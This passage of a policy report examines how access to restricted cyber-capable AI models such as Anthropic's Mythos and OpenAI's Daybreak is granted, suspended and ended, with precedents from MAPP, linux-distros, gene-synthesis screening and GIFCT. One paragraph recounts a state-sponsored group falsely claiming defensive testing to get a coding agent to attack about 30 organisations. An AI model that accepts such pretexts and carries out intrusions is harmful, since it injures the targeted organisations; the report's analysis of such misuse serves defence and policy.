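*Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations that depend on negotiated access. Joint buying could still help, because Anthropic would find it harder to keep 27 governments waiting than one agency. It wouldn't help against a US directive, which Anthropic has to obey whoever the customer is.

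### NATO, other governments and central banks

RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* lists NATO among the organisations that gained access in June. The *Financial Times* report also named NATO. Both reports named ENISA too, which had only been offered access at that point, so NATO may have had only an offer as well. Neither report says what NATO wanted the model for.

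The evidence for other national cyber agencies is weaker still. In June, Latent Space's news digest cited unnamed sources as saying that Anthropic was granting access to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That could include the NCSC, but the digest named no agencies.

The named recipients of Mythos in Asia are companies. RTTNews lists three from South Korea: the electronics maker Samsung, the chipmaker SK Hynix and the mobile operator SK Telecom. The governments of South Korea and Japan reportedly joined OpenAI's programme for governments, but neither is a named member of Glasswing.

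No central bank or financial supervisor appears there either. JPMorganChase has had the model since April, so it could learn of a serious flaw in software its competitors also use before the supervisor responsible for all of them does. Anthropic relaxed its rules on sharing findings in May, so the bank may be free to warn the supervisor, but the supervisor would then depend on a company it oversees for the warning.

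No African, Latin American or South Asian government is publicly known to have received Mythos or asked for it. Some may have, since Anthropic disclosed only the number of countries in Glasswing, and a refused request would become public only if one side disclosed it. Dario Amodei has said he is interested in supplying governments allied with the United States, and has warned against using the technology undemocratically or against citizens. Many governments in Africa and South Asia have no such alliance. If Anthropic strictly required one, it would exclude countries whose hospitals run the same software as hospitals elsewhere.

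Since October, foreign agencies have also been able to seek access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Tests of systems like power grids fall under its top tier, so a British team that wanted to use Mythos to test Britain's grid would need a decision in which the US government takes part but the British government has no stated role.

### Independent organisations

Open-source foundations did better than most governments at getting access. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and Bloomberg Law reported that the June entrants included nonprofits that produce code for wide use. Anthropic gave money to the Apache Software Foundation, but the announcement of the gift doesn't mention access to the model.

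National incident-response teams, which help organisations recover from attacks, aren't among the named members. ThaiCERT's notice about Anthropic's August expansion shows only that Thailand's team was following the programme. Membership of FIRST now counts as evidence for Red Team Access, so many of these teams should find it easier to apply than in April.

No university was named as a Glasswing partner. Academics can apply to Anthropic as individuals, but only for Defense Access. RUSI reports that some security researchers complained that they didn't understand what type of access they had or how far it let them probe a model. Outside evaluators also have no agreed standard for what counts as adequate access for testing a model's safety.

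The named lists include no civil society groups. Anthropic's main test for Glasswing is how many people an attack could affect, which puts these groups at a disadvantage. A group that protects a few hundred journalists from spyware would score close to zero, even though those journalists may face more skilled attackers than most companies do.

### Who has a say in admission?

The US government is the only outside body with a published role in deciding who gets Mythos or OpenAI's restricted models. As far as public documents show, no foreign government, international body or independent organisation takes part. The UK institute tested Mythos and the Commission negotiated for ENISA's access, but neither is reported to have reviewed anyone else's application.

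Allies may not qualify as trusted partners under the American framework. When Axios asked about it in August, the White House and the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

In June, RUSI predicted that this arrangement would have three bad effects. Its predictions can be compared with what happened over the summer.

It first predicted fragmentation, with each company and government setting its own rules for access. It accepts that there are good reasons for tiers, but objects that outsiders can't see who sets them, by what criteria, or what someone refused access can do about it. The label "trusted partner", for example, doesn't specify what the partner may do with a model. The summer's events support the prediction of fragmentation fairly well. Britain had Mythos before its launch but reportedly not version 5.1, and ENISA got Mythos 5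 only after months of bargaining. An agency apparently has to negotiate with each developer, and sometimes again for each version.

RUSI's second concern is exclusion. It overstates this when it writes that the US approach leaves out every other country, since BT and the UK institute got in. Its argument about how excluded countries react is more persuasive. They may build their own models or turn to Chinese open-weight ones. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. Some of the projects it cites are older than Glasswing. For instance, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, so the restriction on Mythos can't have caused it. But the restriction gives the backers of such projects a better argument for funding.

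Woodward and Rogoyski offer a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The possibility of losing access was enough to prompt alternatives, without any ally having to be cut off first. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, Russia revived its own system, and China built another. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

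The third effect is the capture of companies by the state. RUSI argues that companies have a commercial reason to give in, because early-access status can help them win government contracts. Allies may therefore be unable to rely on a company's promise. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, and within two weeks its own government had forbidden it to supply any foreigner without a licence. RUSI proposes a published standard shared by all the developers, so that a company under pressure could point to a common rule. This might have helped OpenAI with an informal request such as the one over GPT-5.6, but it wouldn't have stopped the June directive, which carried criminal penalties.

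### BT and a foreign off-switch

BT, the telecoms group, was the first British company to join Glasswing, according to *BT takes shelter under Anthropic’s Glasswing* (Baldock, 2026). Its head of business services said the model would help protect BT's networks, its customers and "the wider UK". The article appeared on 9 June, three days before the US directive on foreign access.

As a British company, BT counted as a foreign person, so Anthropic needed a licence to supply it. According to Anthropic, the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June was for US organisations, which also excluded BT. It isn't clear how much BT lost, because it had joined to use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it had disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But neither BT nor the British government could prevent a suspension.

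An 18-day interruption probably wouldn't have put BT's customers in danger, because its engineers could still have fixed the flaws they already knew about and its ordinary defences would have kept working. The larger effect is on planning, because BT can't safely make a Mythos model its only way of checking new software before release, so it has to pay for a second method.

OpenAI could supply one, but it answers to the same government. Chinese open-weight models avoid that problem, and BT could run one on its own computers without sending any code to China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the obvious candidate. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment that tested it on 41 exploit-building tasks. The most serious result was running any code the model chose on the target. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 also completed a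 simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The assessors had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would be smaller for customers. Much routine defence, such as sorting alerts and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need the best model.

Running Kimi K3 is expensive too. Its developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors. BT could probably afford that, but a regional water company couldn't.

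### The case for national capability

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, extend this problem from companies to states. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that a foreign government can now withdraw them within days. Attackers can still use open-weight models or ordinary commercial accounts, so a state could lose the best defensive tool while facing attackers whose models are nearly as capable.

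The natural remedy would be a national frontier model, but according to the paper, that is out of reach for nearly every country. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power, and one large training run will probably cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. National projects also tend to keep some of the dependence they were meant to remove. About 70 per cent of those in an index the paper cites have a foreign partner, usually American.

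They recommend cheaper measures. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a state can run open or licensed models on computers it controls. They advise it to store the weights itself, since the US government could also restrict Chinese open models, and to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They also want developers to keep serving allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when general access stops. With such a guarantee in June, BT might have kept access to Mythos while ordinary users lost it.

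The paper argues that governments tend to reuse powers once they have demonstrated them, so June may not have been a one-off. The government's later role in admission makes this plausible. However, the government reversed itself within weeks, and Anthropic loses money whenever it can't serve foreigners. The paper is also a draft without peer review and generalises from a single case, as it acknowledges.

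Their weakest claim is about urgency. They concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures such as unpatched systems, and that a pound spent fixing those almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent training models. The thousands of findings still waiting for patches support this, because a country with few engineers to fix flaws won't gain much from a better way of finding them. This makes a national frontier model a poor purchase, but it doesn't weaken the case for negotiated guarantees, which cost very little.

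### Would wider sharing be too dangerous?

Every new member adds accounts that someone could steal. Justin Beals, who runs a cybersecurity startup, told SiliconANGLE that "the organizations cleared to use [the models] become high-value targets" and argued for continuous checks on whoever gets access. A national cyber agency may protect its accounts better than a small software firm does, but it also attracts foreign spies.

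A member could also misuse the model itself. Many governments attack foreign networks as well as defending their own. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group told Anthropic's coding agent that the group was doing defensive testing, then used the agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group used a commercial product. Coalition membership would have given it a more capable model and made its claim of defensive testing more believable.

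These are good reasons to be careful about sharing Mythos for defence, which involves many users over a long time. Developers can reduce the risk by having a security firm run the model and give the foreign agency only reviewed findings, as Anthropic already allows for private clients. Testing is much less risky because a few named evaluators could work for a fixed period in an environment the developer controls. Sharing Mythos 5.1 with the UK institute on those terms would have added little to the chance of theft, because about 200 organisations had already been offered an earlier version.

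The danger of theft is no reason to deny allies a say in admission, because they wouldn't need access to the model. A British official could help Anthropic review British applicants without an account, and might know that a firm was a front when US officials didn't. The official could also favour national champions or delay a competitor, but so could the US government, which already has a say.

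## How does access end?

Access to a restricted model can end in five ways: a member leaves, the developer removes a member, a government orders a cut-off, the developer drops a commitment that others relied on, or the restriction expires because the model or an equivalent becomes generally available. An exit clause is a term that sets out how any of these happens. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some exit clauses, mostly in the standard contracts they use for all their business customers.

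### A member leaves

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer can end the contract at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end it without a reason. OpenAI's services agreement, in its May 2025 version, runs for a fixed term. A customer can end it early if OpenAI doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days, and in a few other cases, such as an update that materially reduces what the service can do. A customer that has committed to a minimum spend is still bound by it if it no longer wants the service.

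Glasswing partners signed agreements that aren't public, so their exit terms may differ. No member is publicly known to have left Glasswing or Daybreak by choice, and members have little reason to leave formally when they can just stop using the model. A departure matters to everyone else mainly because the former member still knows about flaws that haven't been fixed.

### The developer removes a member

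Anthropic has "sole discretion" over access to the Cyber Verification Program only when it sees a violation of its policies, but it alone decides whether there was one. The program's rules set no notice period for removal and mention no appeal. They name one specific ground for removal, serving customers through a service or product that Anthropic hasn't approved. A testing firm with Red Team Access could therefore lose it by running the model on a client's network before Anthropic has approved that service, even if the client had asked for the test.

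A member can also lose access by taking on new work. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email from early September, limits the customer to the uses it described in its application and allows Anthropic to revoke or narrow the approval. A team approved for malware analysis that moved on to writing exploits might break this limit without meaning any harm.

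Access can end automatically. Red Team Access allows 75 users in Anthropic's developer console, and administrators count toward that limit. If a team with 75 users appoints one more administrator, all its workspaces lose access until the team is back within the limit. This is harsh, but the team can see what went wrong and easily fix it.

The 30 days' notice in the Commercial Terms probably doesn't protect a removed member. It applies when Anthropic ends the whole contract, and a customer removed from the program could still have a contract for the ordinary models. Under the same terms, if a dispute isn't settled within 45 days, either side can take it to an arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers. But the arbitrator would decide whether Anthropic broke the contract, which is hard to show when the rules leave decisions about access to Anthropic. The 45-day wait is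 also too long for a tester whose job lasts two weeks.

OpenAI's troubleshooting guide is clearer about one kind of removal. Individuals can lose approval if they switch off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. They should receive a notice that lets them tell which requirement they no longer meet. Even after fixing the problem, they have to verify their identity again to regain access, and OpenAI may refuse them.

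### The August removals at OpenAI

The best-documented removals happened on 19 August 2026, when some individual users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue lost access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced plans nine days earlier for stronger checks against unauthorised users. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said they had been approved on 11 August, and another said they had used Blue for only one day. Several said they had received no warning.

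OpenAI confirmed the removals. In the thread, it blamed a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and said it had emailed them instructions for verifying again. A day after the removals, OpenAI wrote on its help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. "This was our error", it wrote. OpenAI didn't accuse these users of misuse or say how many there were. Some may well have been security researchers, but the forum posts don't establish who they were.

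It's unclear what the error was. OpenAI may have discovered that its checks had approved people they should have rejected. The help page describes a correction followed by removals, which fits this reading. But one user reported that OpenAI's system still listed them as eligible after they lost access, which would fit a fault that removed the wrong people. The difference matters to users because anyone wrongly removed should get access back without having to qualify again.

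Verifying again didn't work for several of them. One said the identity check succeeded but OpenAI's system still recorded a failure. Another failed three times and then could no longer start the process. On its help page, OpenAI told affected users to reapply but also said that verification did not support "retries or appeals". By late November it had removed that sentence and allowed some users another attempt.

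Nobody in the thread, or in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, reported getting access back. Some users may have regained it without saying so, since people have less reason to post once their problem is solved. OpenAI admitted the removal and its cause, so both are certain. The only evidence for the failed attempts is users' own accounts, though several describe the same thing.

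OpenAI can give notice when a change isn't urgent. On 20 August, its help page listed a 1 September deadline for existing individual users to set up a hardware key. OpenAI later extended the deadline to 1 October.

### A government orders a cut-off

The standard contracts give the customer almost no protection when access ends. Anthropic may end a contract immediately if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to supply the customer, or it may suspend the service. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore the service once the cause is resolved, but accepts no liability for what happens to the customer in the meantime. OpenAI may also suspend access where the law requires it.

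Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June fits these terms, and it also cut off Americans whom the government's directive did not cover. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes the writer Garrison Lovely, who speculated that officials used export controls because they were "the closest thing to pulling the plug" the government had. If he is right, fewer users might have lost access had officials had a more limited legal power. A customer that wanted its access back had to challenge the government, since Anthropic was only obeying it.

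### The developer drops a commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities in its models. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

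There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models will soon come from companies that were less willing to stop. But the new policy lets Anthropic continue when competition makes pausing hard, which is when a pledge to pause is most useful.

Nobody lost access to a model as a result of this, but it matters for the coalitions because Anthropic launched Glasswing six weeks later, and the restriction on Mythos is also a decision the company can reverse. The same reasoning about competitors could lead Anthropic to lift the restriction once a rival releases an equally capable model. That might be the right decision, but outsiders who had planned around the restriction would have no say in it.

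Depending on its terms, a contract gives a member somewhat more protection than a policy does. Anthropic can change its standard terms by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days, or immediately if the law has changed. Other amendments need both parties' signatures. A hospital that wants a dependable right to notice should therefore get it in a signed agreement rather than rely on a web page.

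### The restriction expires

On 2 June, Anthropic said it was working to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, but first needed safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. It released Fable 5 seven days later. Fable 5 passes high-risk questions to an older model, so the public got a Mythos-class model for ordinary work without its full ability to attack software. That restriction is a simpler explanation for the quick release than a week of unusually fast progress on safeguards, though such progress is possible.

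Fable 5 therefore made the model generally available but lifted only part of the restriction. The remaining limits have loosened in stages, most recently with the new tiers of the Cyber Verification Program, but neither the program's rules nor the Commercial Terms set a date or a test for ending them.

If anyone could download an equally capable model, the restriction would end in practice even if Anthropic did nothing. But no published rule requires Anthropic to lift the restriction then.

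A developer can also withdraw a restricted model before the public ever gets it. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API (the interface customers' programs use to access the model) on 1 February 2027. It tells customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. For some, that may be a less capable model, because the newer cyber models require Daybreak Red, which approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber doesn't include.

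### What has to survive an exit

Suppose a bank leaves Glasswing with records of 40 unfixed flaws in a library that other banks use. No matter why the bank left, someone still has to protect those records from theft and get them to the people who can fix the flaws.

Under Anthropic's standard terms, the customer owns what the model produces, and Anthropic's duty to keep it confidential continues after the contract ends. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement doesn't list the confidentiality section among the clauses that survive termination. It does preserve obligations that arose before termination, which may cover secrets already shared, but a customer with records of zero-days would want an explicit term.

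Secrecy can also do harm, as Glasswing's first rules showed. Anthropic at first required participants to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. According to Anthropic's account in teiss, partners had wanted confidentiality themselves, partly because they feared becoming targets. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic could have required secrecy in every agreement because some partners asked for it. Since May, partners may share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, government agencies, maintainers, the media and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms.

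Former members, like current ones, need permission to warn others about software flaws. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, smaller banks outside Glasswing depend on partners such as JPMorganChase to tell them about flaws in shared software. If a departing bank kept its duty of secrecy but lost its permission to share findings, it could not warn those smaller banks.

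The departing bank has permission to report the 40 flaws it found, but Anthropic's coordinated disclosure policy doesn't oblige it to, because that policy covers flaws that Anthropic discovers. The bank might patch its own copy of the library and tell no one, leaving the library's other users exposed. An exit clause should require the bank to report the flaws.

Deleting a member's data quickly when access ends protects any unfixed flaws it describes, but may also destroy logs that a removed member could use to prove its innocence. Anthropic normally keeps program members' data to look for misuse, but its Commercial Terms require it to destroy confidential information when the customer asks, except for backups and whatever the law requires it to keep. OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days of the end of a contract, with exceptions that include abusive material. The developer should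 keep the logs a removed member might need, with access restricted, until any appeal is over.

A hospital or grid operator also has to keep working after losing access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants keep using its public models, and OpenAI says that losing trusted access doesn't delete a user's account or chats. With a public model, a hospital could still sort alerts and patch known flaws, but it might have trouble proving that a newly reported flaw was exploitable. A grid operator in the middle of a test would need its results and enough time to return its systems to normal. Neither can count on compensation, because Anthropic generally limits its liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and owes nothing for a suspension that its terms allow.

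### Should the restriction have an end date?

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date or after a set event unless someone renews it. The best argument for one is that it requires Anthropic to explain why the restriction should continue. Otherwise, outsiders have to persuade Anthropic to lift the restriction, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence they would need.

Commercial interests strengthen the argument for an end date. A security vendor with Mythos has no reason to ask for wider access, since its competitors would get the model too. Anthropic earns money from approved users and gains influence by choosing them, but it would also earn money from a wider release, so its interests are mixed. An end date would reduce the need to guess at its motives.

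A serious objection to a fixed date is that it may release a capability too early. Suppose Anthropic had set the date at one year after the launch, 7 April 2027. At the autumn's rate of patching, maintainers would still have nearly 4,000 of the open-source findings already reported to them to resolve on that date. Many of those won't need a security fix, but an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Attackers could also plan around a published date.

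The objection is strong against a clause that switches off the safeguards automatically, but a sunset clause could instead set a date after which Anthropic must justify keeping the restriction. Anthropic could renew the restriction for six months if it published its evidence and an outside reviewer agreed that the danger remained. If the reviewer disagreed, access would widen one tier at a time and monitoring would continue. The clause should also bring the review forward if a comparable open-weight model appears.

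This doesn't remove the risk entirely. A reviewer who fears blame for an attack may renew the restrictions every time, making the clause a formality. A reviewer can also approve a release too soon, but a hosted model is easier to withdraw than a downloadable one, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 in June. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo exploits that attackers have already built, so the first stage of any release should be small.

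### Model clauses for one member

Suppose a European electricity company uses a Mythos model to test its own software and has enough bargaining power to negotiate exit terms. The table gives a possible set of clauses. The time limits are suggestions, and a developer might reasonably want different ones.

| Clause | Term |
|---|---|
| Notice | The developer gives 30 days' written notice before it removes the member or narrows its access, except in an emergency or under a legal order. The member may leave at any time. |
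| Reasons | The notice names the rule and the facts. The developer may keep its detection methods from the member, but not from the appeal reviewer. |
| Emergency suspension | The developer may suspend access at once for a stolen account, serious misuse or a fault in its own checks. It explains within 24 hours and restores access after 14 days unless the reviewer extends the suspension. |
| Legal order | The developer obeys, sends the member whatever it may lawfully disclose, asks for an exemption for essential services and restores access within two working days after the order ends. |
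| Independent appeal | A reviewer with no stake in the developer or the member's competitors decides within 14 days and can order the developer to restore access. The developer pays. |
| Open findings | The member can export its findings every week, and for 30 days after access ends. Within seven days of the end, it reports every unreported flaw to the maintainer or a coordinator. Unfixed flaws stay confidential, but the member may warn those at risk. The developer preserves relevant logs until any appeal is over. |
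| Renewal date | Approval lasts 12 months and renews unless the developer gives notice. At each renewal, the developer publishes its reasons for still restricting the model. |

The clauses have drawbacks. A malicious member could use thirty days' notice to build exploits, so the developer would have to use the emergency clause against anyone it suspected of misuse. The reviewer would see logs full of unfixed flaws and become a target too, so it would need to be vetted at least as strictly as the members. The clauses also work better for a few hundred organisations than for thousands of individuals, although a reviewer could decide similar cases together, as one user on OpenAI's forum asked the company to do.

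The case of an OpenAI user who lost access to Daybreak Blue on 19 August shows how the clauses would work. If OpenAI had discovered that its checks were letting the wrong people in, it would have been justified in suspending access immediately, because it couldn't yet tell which users were genuine. It would then have had to explain the fault by 20 August. Calling it "a technical issue" would not have been enough, because the user needed to know whether the original approval was in doubt.

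By 2 September, OpenAI would have had to restore this user's access or show the reviewer why they shouldn't have it. A user who failed verification again could have learned which requirement they didn't meet, and the reviewer could have checked whether the same fault had caused the new result. One user reported that even opening old chats in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, produced an error once the Daybreak model was no longer available. The clause on open findings would have helped here, since a weekly export would have kept that work available. The user still might not have been reinstated, because the reviewer might have found that they had never qualified.

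The clauses would have helped the electricity company much less on 12 June, when the government's directive arrived. Anthropic couldn't have given 30 days' notice, the 14-day limit wouldn't have applied to a legal order, and a private reviewer can't overrule the Commerce Department. Anthropic would have had to pass on what it could of the letter, which gave no specific reason, and ask for an exemption. The request would have had some chance, because Commerce exempted some American infrastructure providers two weeks later, but a European company would probably have kept waiting. The controls ended on 30 June, so the company would have regained access by 2 July.

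The weekly export of findings would have been the most useful protection. The government's theory treated a model's answer to a foreign user as an export, so Anthropic's lawyers might have hesitated to send stored findings to Europe while the directive was in force. If the company already had its own copy, it could have kept reporting and patching the flaws it knew about. It would have needed its own engineers or another model to look for new ones during those weeks.

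## What do older private gatekeepers show?

Private groups controlled access to dangerous information and materials long before Anthropic restricted Mythos. Microsoft tells selected security firms about flaws in its products before it releases the patches, and a mailing list called linux-distros does something similar for the makers of Linux systems. DNA synthesis companies screen their customers, and technology companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist content. American nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants, though they don't ration anything. All five arrangements are at least nine years old, so there is more evidence of how they fail than there is for Glasswing or Daybreak.

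### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on one Tuesday a month. Each patch helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. Maarten Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), wrote that Microsoft created the program in 2008 because antivirus makers were racing attackers to do this analysis.

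MAPP members get a technical description of each flaw, instructions for detecting attacks on it and sometimes a proof of concept. This is a harmless file that triggers the flaw so that members can test their products. Members pay nothing, but they mustn't release their protection before the patch comes out. If a hospital then spends a week testing the patch with its own software, its antivirus program gives it some protection during that week.

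Microsoft publishes the conditions for joining. An applicant must sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, build its own protections, sign a non-disclosure agreement and show that it can keep the data safe. Makers of attack tools, including penetration-testing kits, can't join. Members must also prove that they use the data by reporting, thirty days after each round of patches, which flaws they built protections for. Microsoft can suspend or expel those that fall short. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* calls the conditions objective and measurable but leaves membership decisions to the company's "sole discretion", the same phrase Anthropic uses about withdrawing access.

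The best-documented removal followed a leak in 2012. Two days after Microsoft patched a flaw that March, code that exploited it appeared in public. According to Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012), the code seemed to match what the company had given MAPP members. In May, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security company, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Wee didn't say how Microsoft identified the firm or whether the firm could contest the decision.

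Microsoft suspected at least two more Chinese members in 2021, after a hacking campaign against its Exchange mail servers. New Chinese rules on software flaws, described in *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), took effect that September. They require companies in China to report any flaw they discover to a government ministry within 48 hours. Cary's research indicates that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can read those reports.

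In July 2025 hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, the day before a planned patch. They breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted 19 Chinese companies among the roughly 100 members of MAPP, Microsoft's program for giving companies advance notice of patches, and found that 12 of the 19 also supplied flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security. Most members got 24 hours' notice, which fits the timing of the attack. But a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking competition in Berlin in mid-May, so the attackers also had seven weeks to work it out themselves. Microsoft said it had "multiple working theories" and has not publicly blamed a member.

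Microsoft changed the rules anyway. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says that members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer get proof-of-concept code, only a general description released at the same time as the patch. Microsoft's current rules give these firms general information slightly earlier, six hours before the patch. Other members get 24 hours' or five days' notice, depending on their tier, and Microsoft invites a few to help test its guidance.

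Six hours is well short of the 48 that Chinese law allows for a report, so a firm can obey the law without telling the ministry anything before the patch is public. A firm that wants to help its government can still pass the information on at once, but it has much less to pass on. The rule also means Microsoft doesn't have to prove who leaked. But honest Chinese firms and their customers get protection later because of a law they didn't write.

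The US government has no stated role in MAPP, but it has affected its membership. Microsoft removed Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020 after the US government placed export controls on them.

### The linux-distros list

Linux comes in many versions, called distributions, which share much of their code. When someone finds a flaw in the shared code, each distribution has to release its own fix, and the first to release one exposes users of the others. The linux-distros mailing list lets the distributions prepare their fixes in private and release them together.

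The security project Openwall runs a security contact list for Linux distributions, and its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules and names the members. In May 2025 the list had 21 members, ranging from volunteer projects such as Arch and Gentoo to teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A companion list adds four other operating systems.

The list has nine criteria for membership. A distribution needs users outside its own organisation and a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or an outsider long active in the open-source security community, must vouch for at least one of the people applying. Applicants make their case on oss-security, a public mailing list where anyone can comment. Requiring someone to vouch favours people with connections, but outsiders can see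 how those connections are used because the applications are public.

Members also take on jobs, and the page names who is responsible for many of them. For example, Red Hat develops fixes, and Ubuntu tests patches with Amazon as its backup. Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They can't share it with customers, or even with colleagues elsewhere in the same company. If a member leaks information, it must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate, and explain what it will do to prevent another leak. The rules on leaks don't mention expulsion.

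The list's managers allow an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, of at most 14 days and prefer less than seven. After that, the reporter must publish enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw too. The 14-day limit is far stricter than the 90 days usual elsewhere. It suits a list whose members only have to package a fix, but a maintainer who still has to write the fix may need longer. *linux-distros relaxed their rules* (Tarreau, 2023) reports that the managers also had to compromise with the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, and relaxed the rules in 2023 to suit how the kernel team works.

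The limit mostly works, according to figures from Openwall (2026). Members received 139 reports between January and October 2026, and the median embargo was 6.7 days. But in five of the ten months, at least one report reached the public list more than three days late. The longest delay was nearly 58 days, for a report on start-up software whose author had asked for 90. Whoever published it called it "AI slop", so the secrecy probably protected nothing. In a couple of the other long cases, someone had already published the flaw elsewhere.

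Other embargoes ended early. On 7 May a researcher told the list about Dirty Frag, a flaw in all the major distributions that let any user of a machine take full control of it. He had asked for five days of secrecy, but the embargo lasted about four hours. The fix was already in the kernel's public code, and someone else had noticed it, realised what it was for and said so. A week later the same thing happened to another kernel flaw, which became public less than three and a half hours after it reached the list.

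AI makes both problems worse. The list received three reports in January and 22 in October. Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, wrote in April that he was tempted to treat anything found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to "give up trying to pretend there's any point to working it under embargo". In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied that other maintainers facing similar surges in reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. The argument against embargoes is strongest for flaws that public models can find. If only Mythos can find a flaw, secrecy allows more time to fix it, but only until someone else has a model as good.

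### DNA made to order

Gene synthesis companies build DNA from sequences that customers send them. A piece of a virus's DNA is usually harmless alone, but a skilled person could use it to help rebuild the virus. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from EBRC, an American association of bioengineers.

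IGSC members agree to a common protocol. They compare the full sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens, according to the IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, and they screen the customer. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same sequence. The IGSC publishes the protocol, so outsiders can see what its members have promised. The consortium decides which companies can join but leaves them to choose which customers to supply.

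One weakness is that some companies don't join. The five founders made 80 per cent of all synthetic genes in 2009, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, but a customer whom a member turned away could still try the companies that made the rest. A company that doesn't screen also saves money and may win the sale. The consortium is not publicly known to have expelled anyone, and expulsion would be a weak punishment because the company could keep selling DNA.

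American rules have only partly filled this gap. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services recommended that suppliers screen both customers and sequences. Its later guidance also covers people who use synthetic DNA, and EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) takes that guidance into account. Companies can legally ignore guidance. A 2024 White House framework tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Even the original version did little about private buyers without federal funding.

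It is also hard to know how well members screen orders. Experts disagree about which sequences are dangerous, so a company can miss an order that one expert would have stopped and still claim to have followed the protocol. An IGSC working group described this problem in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* and built a prototype set of test sequences that companies could run through their systems to compare results. The consortium had published its protocol more than a decade before it had this prototype.

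### Fingerprints of terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) controls something much less dangerous than a zero-day or a virus, but its decisions affect more people. Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced it in June 2017, according to GIFCT's *Who We Are*.

When a member of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism removes a terrorist video, it can add a hash of the video to a shared database. Unlike the cryptographic hashes Anthropic publishes, these hashes are similar for images that look alike, so other members can use them to find copies. Each member decides for itself whether to delete any copies it finds. Digital Watch's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database* explains how this works.

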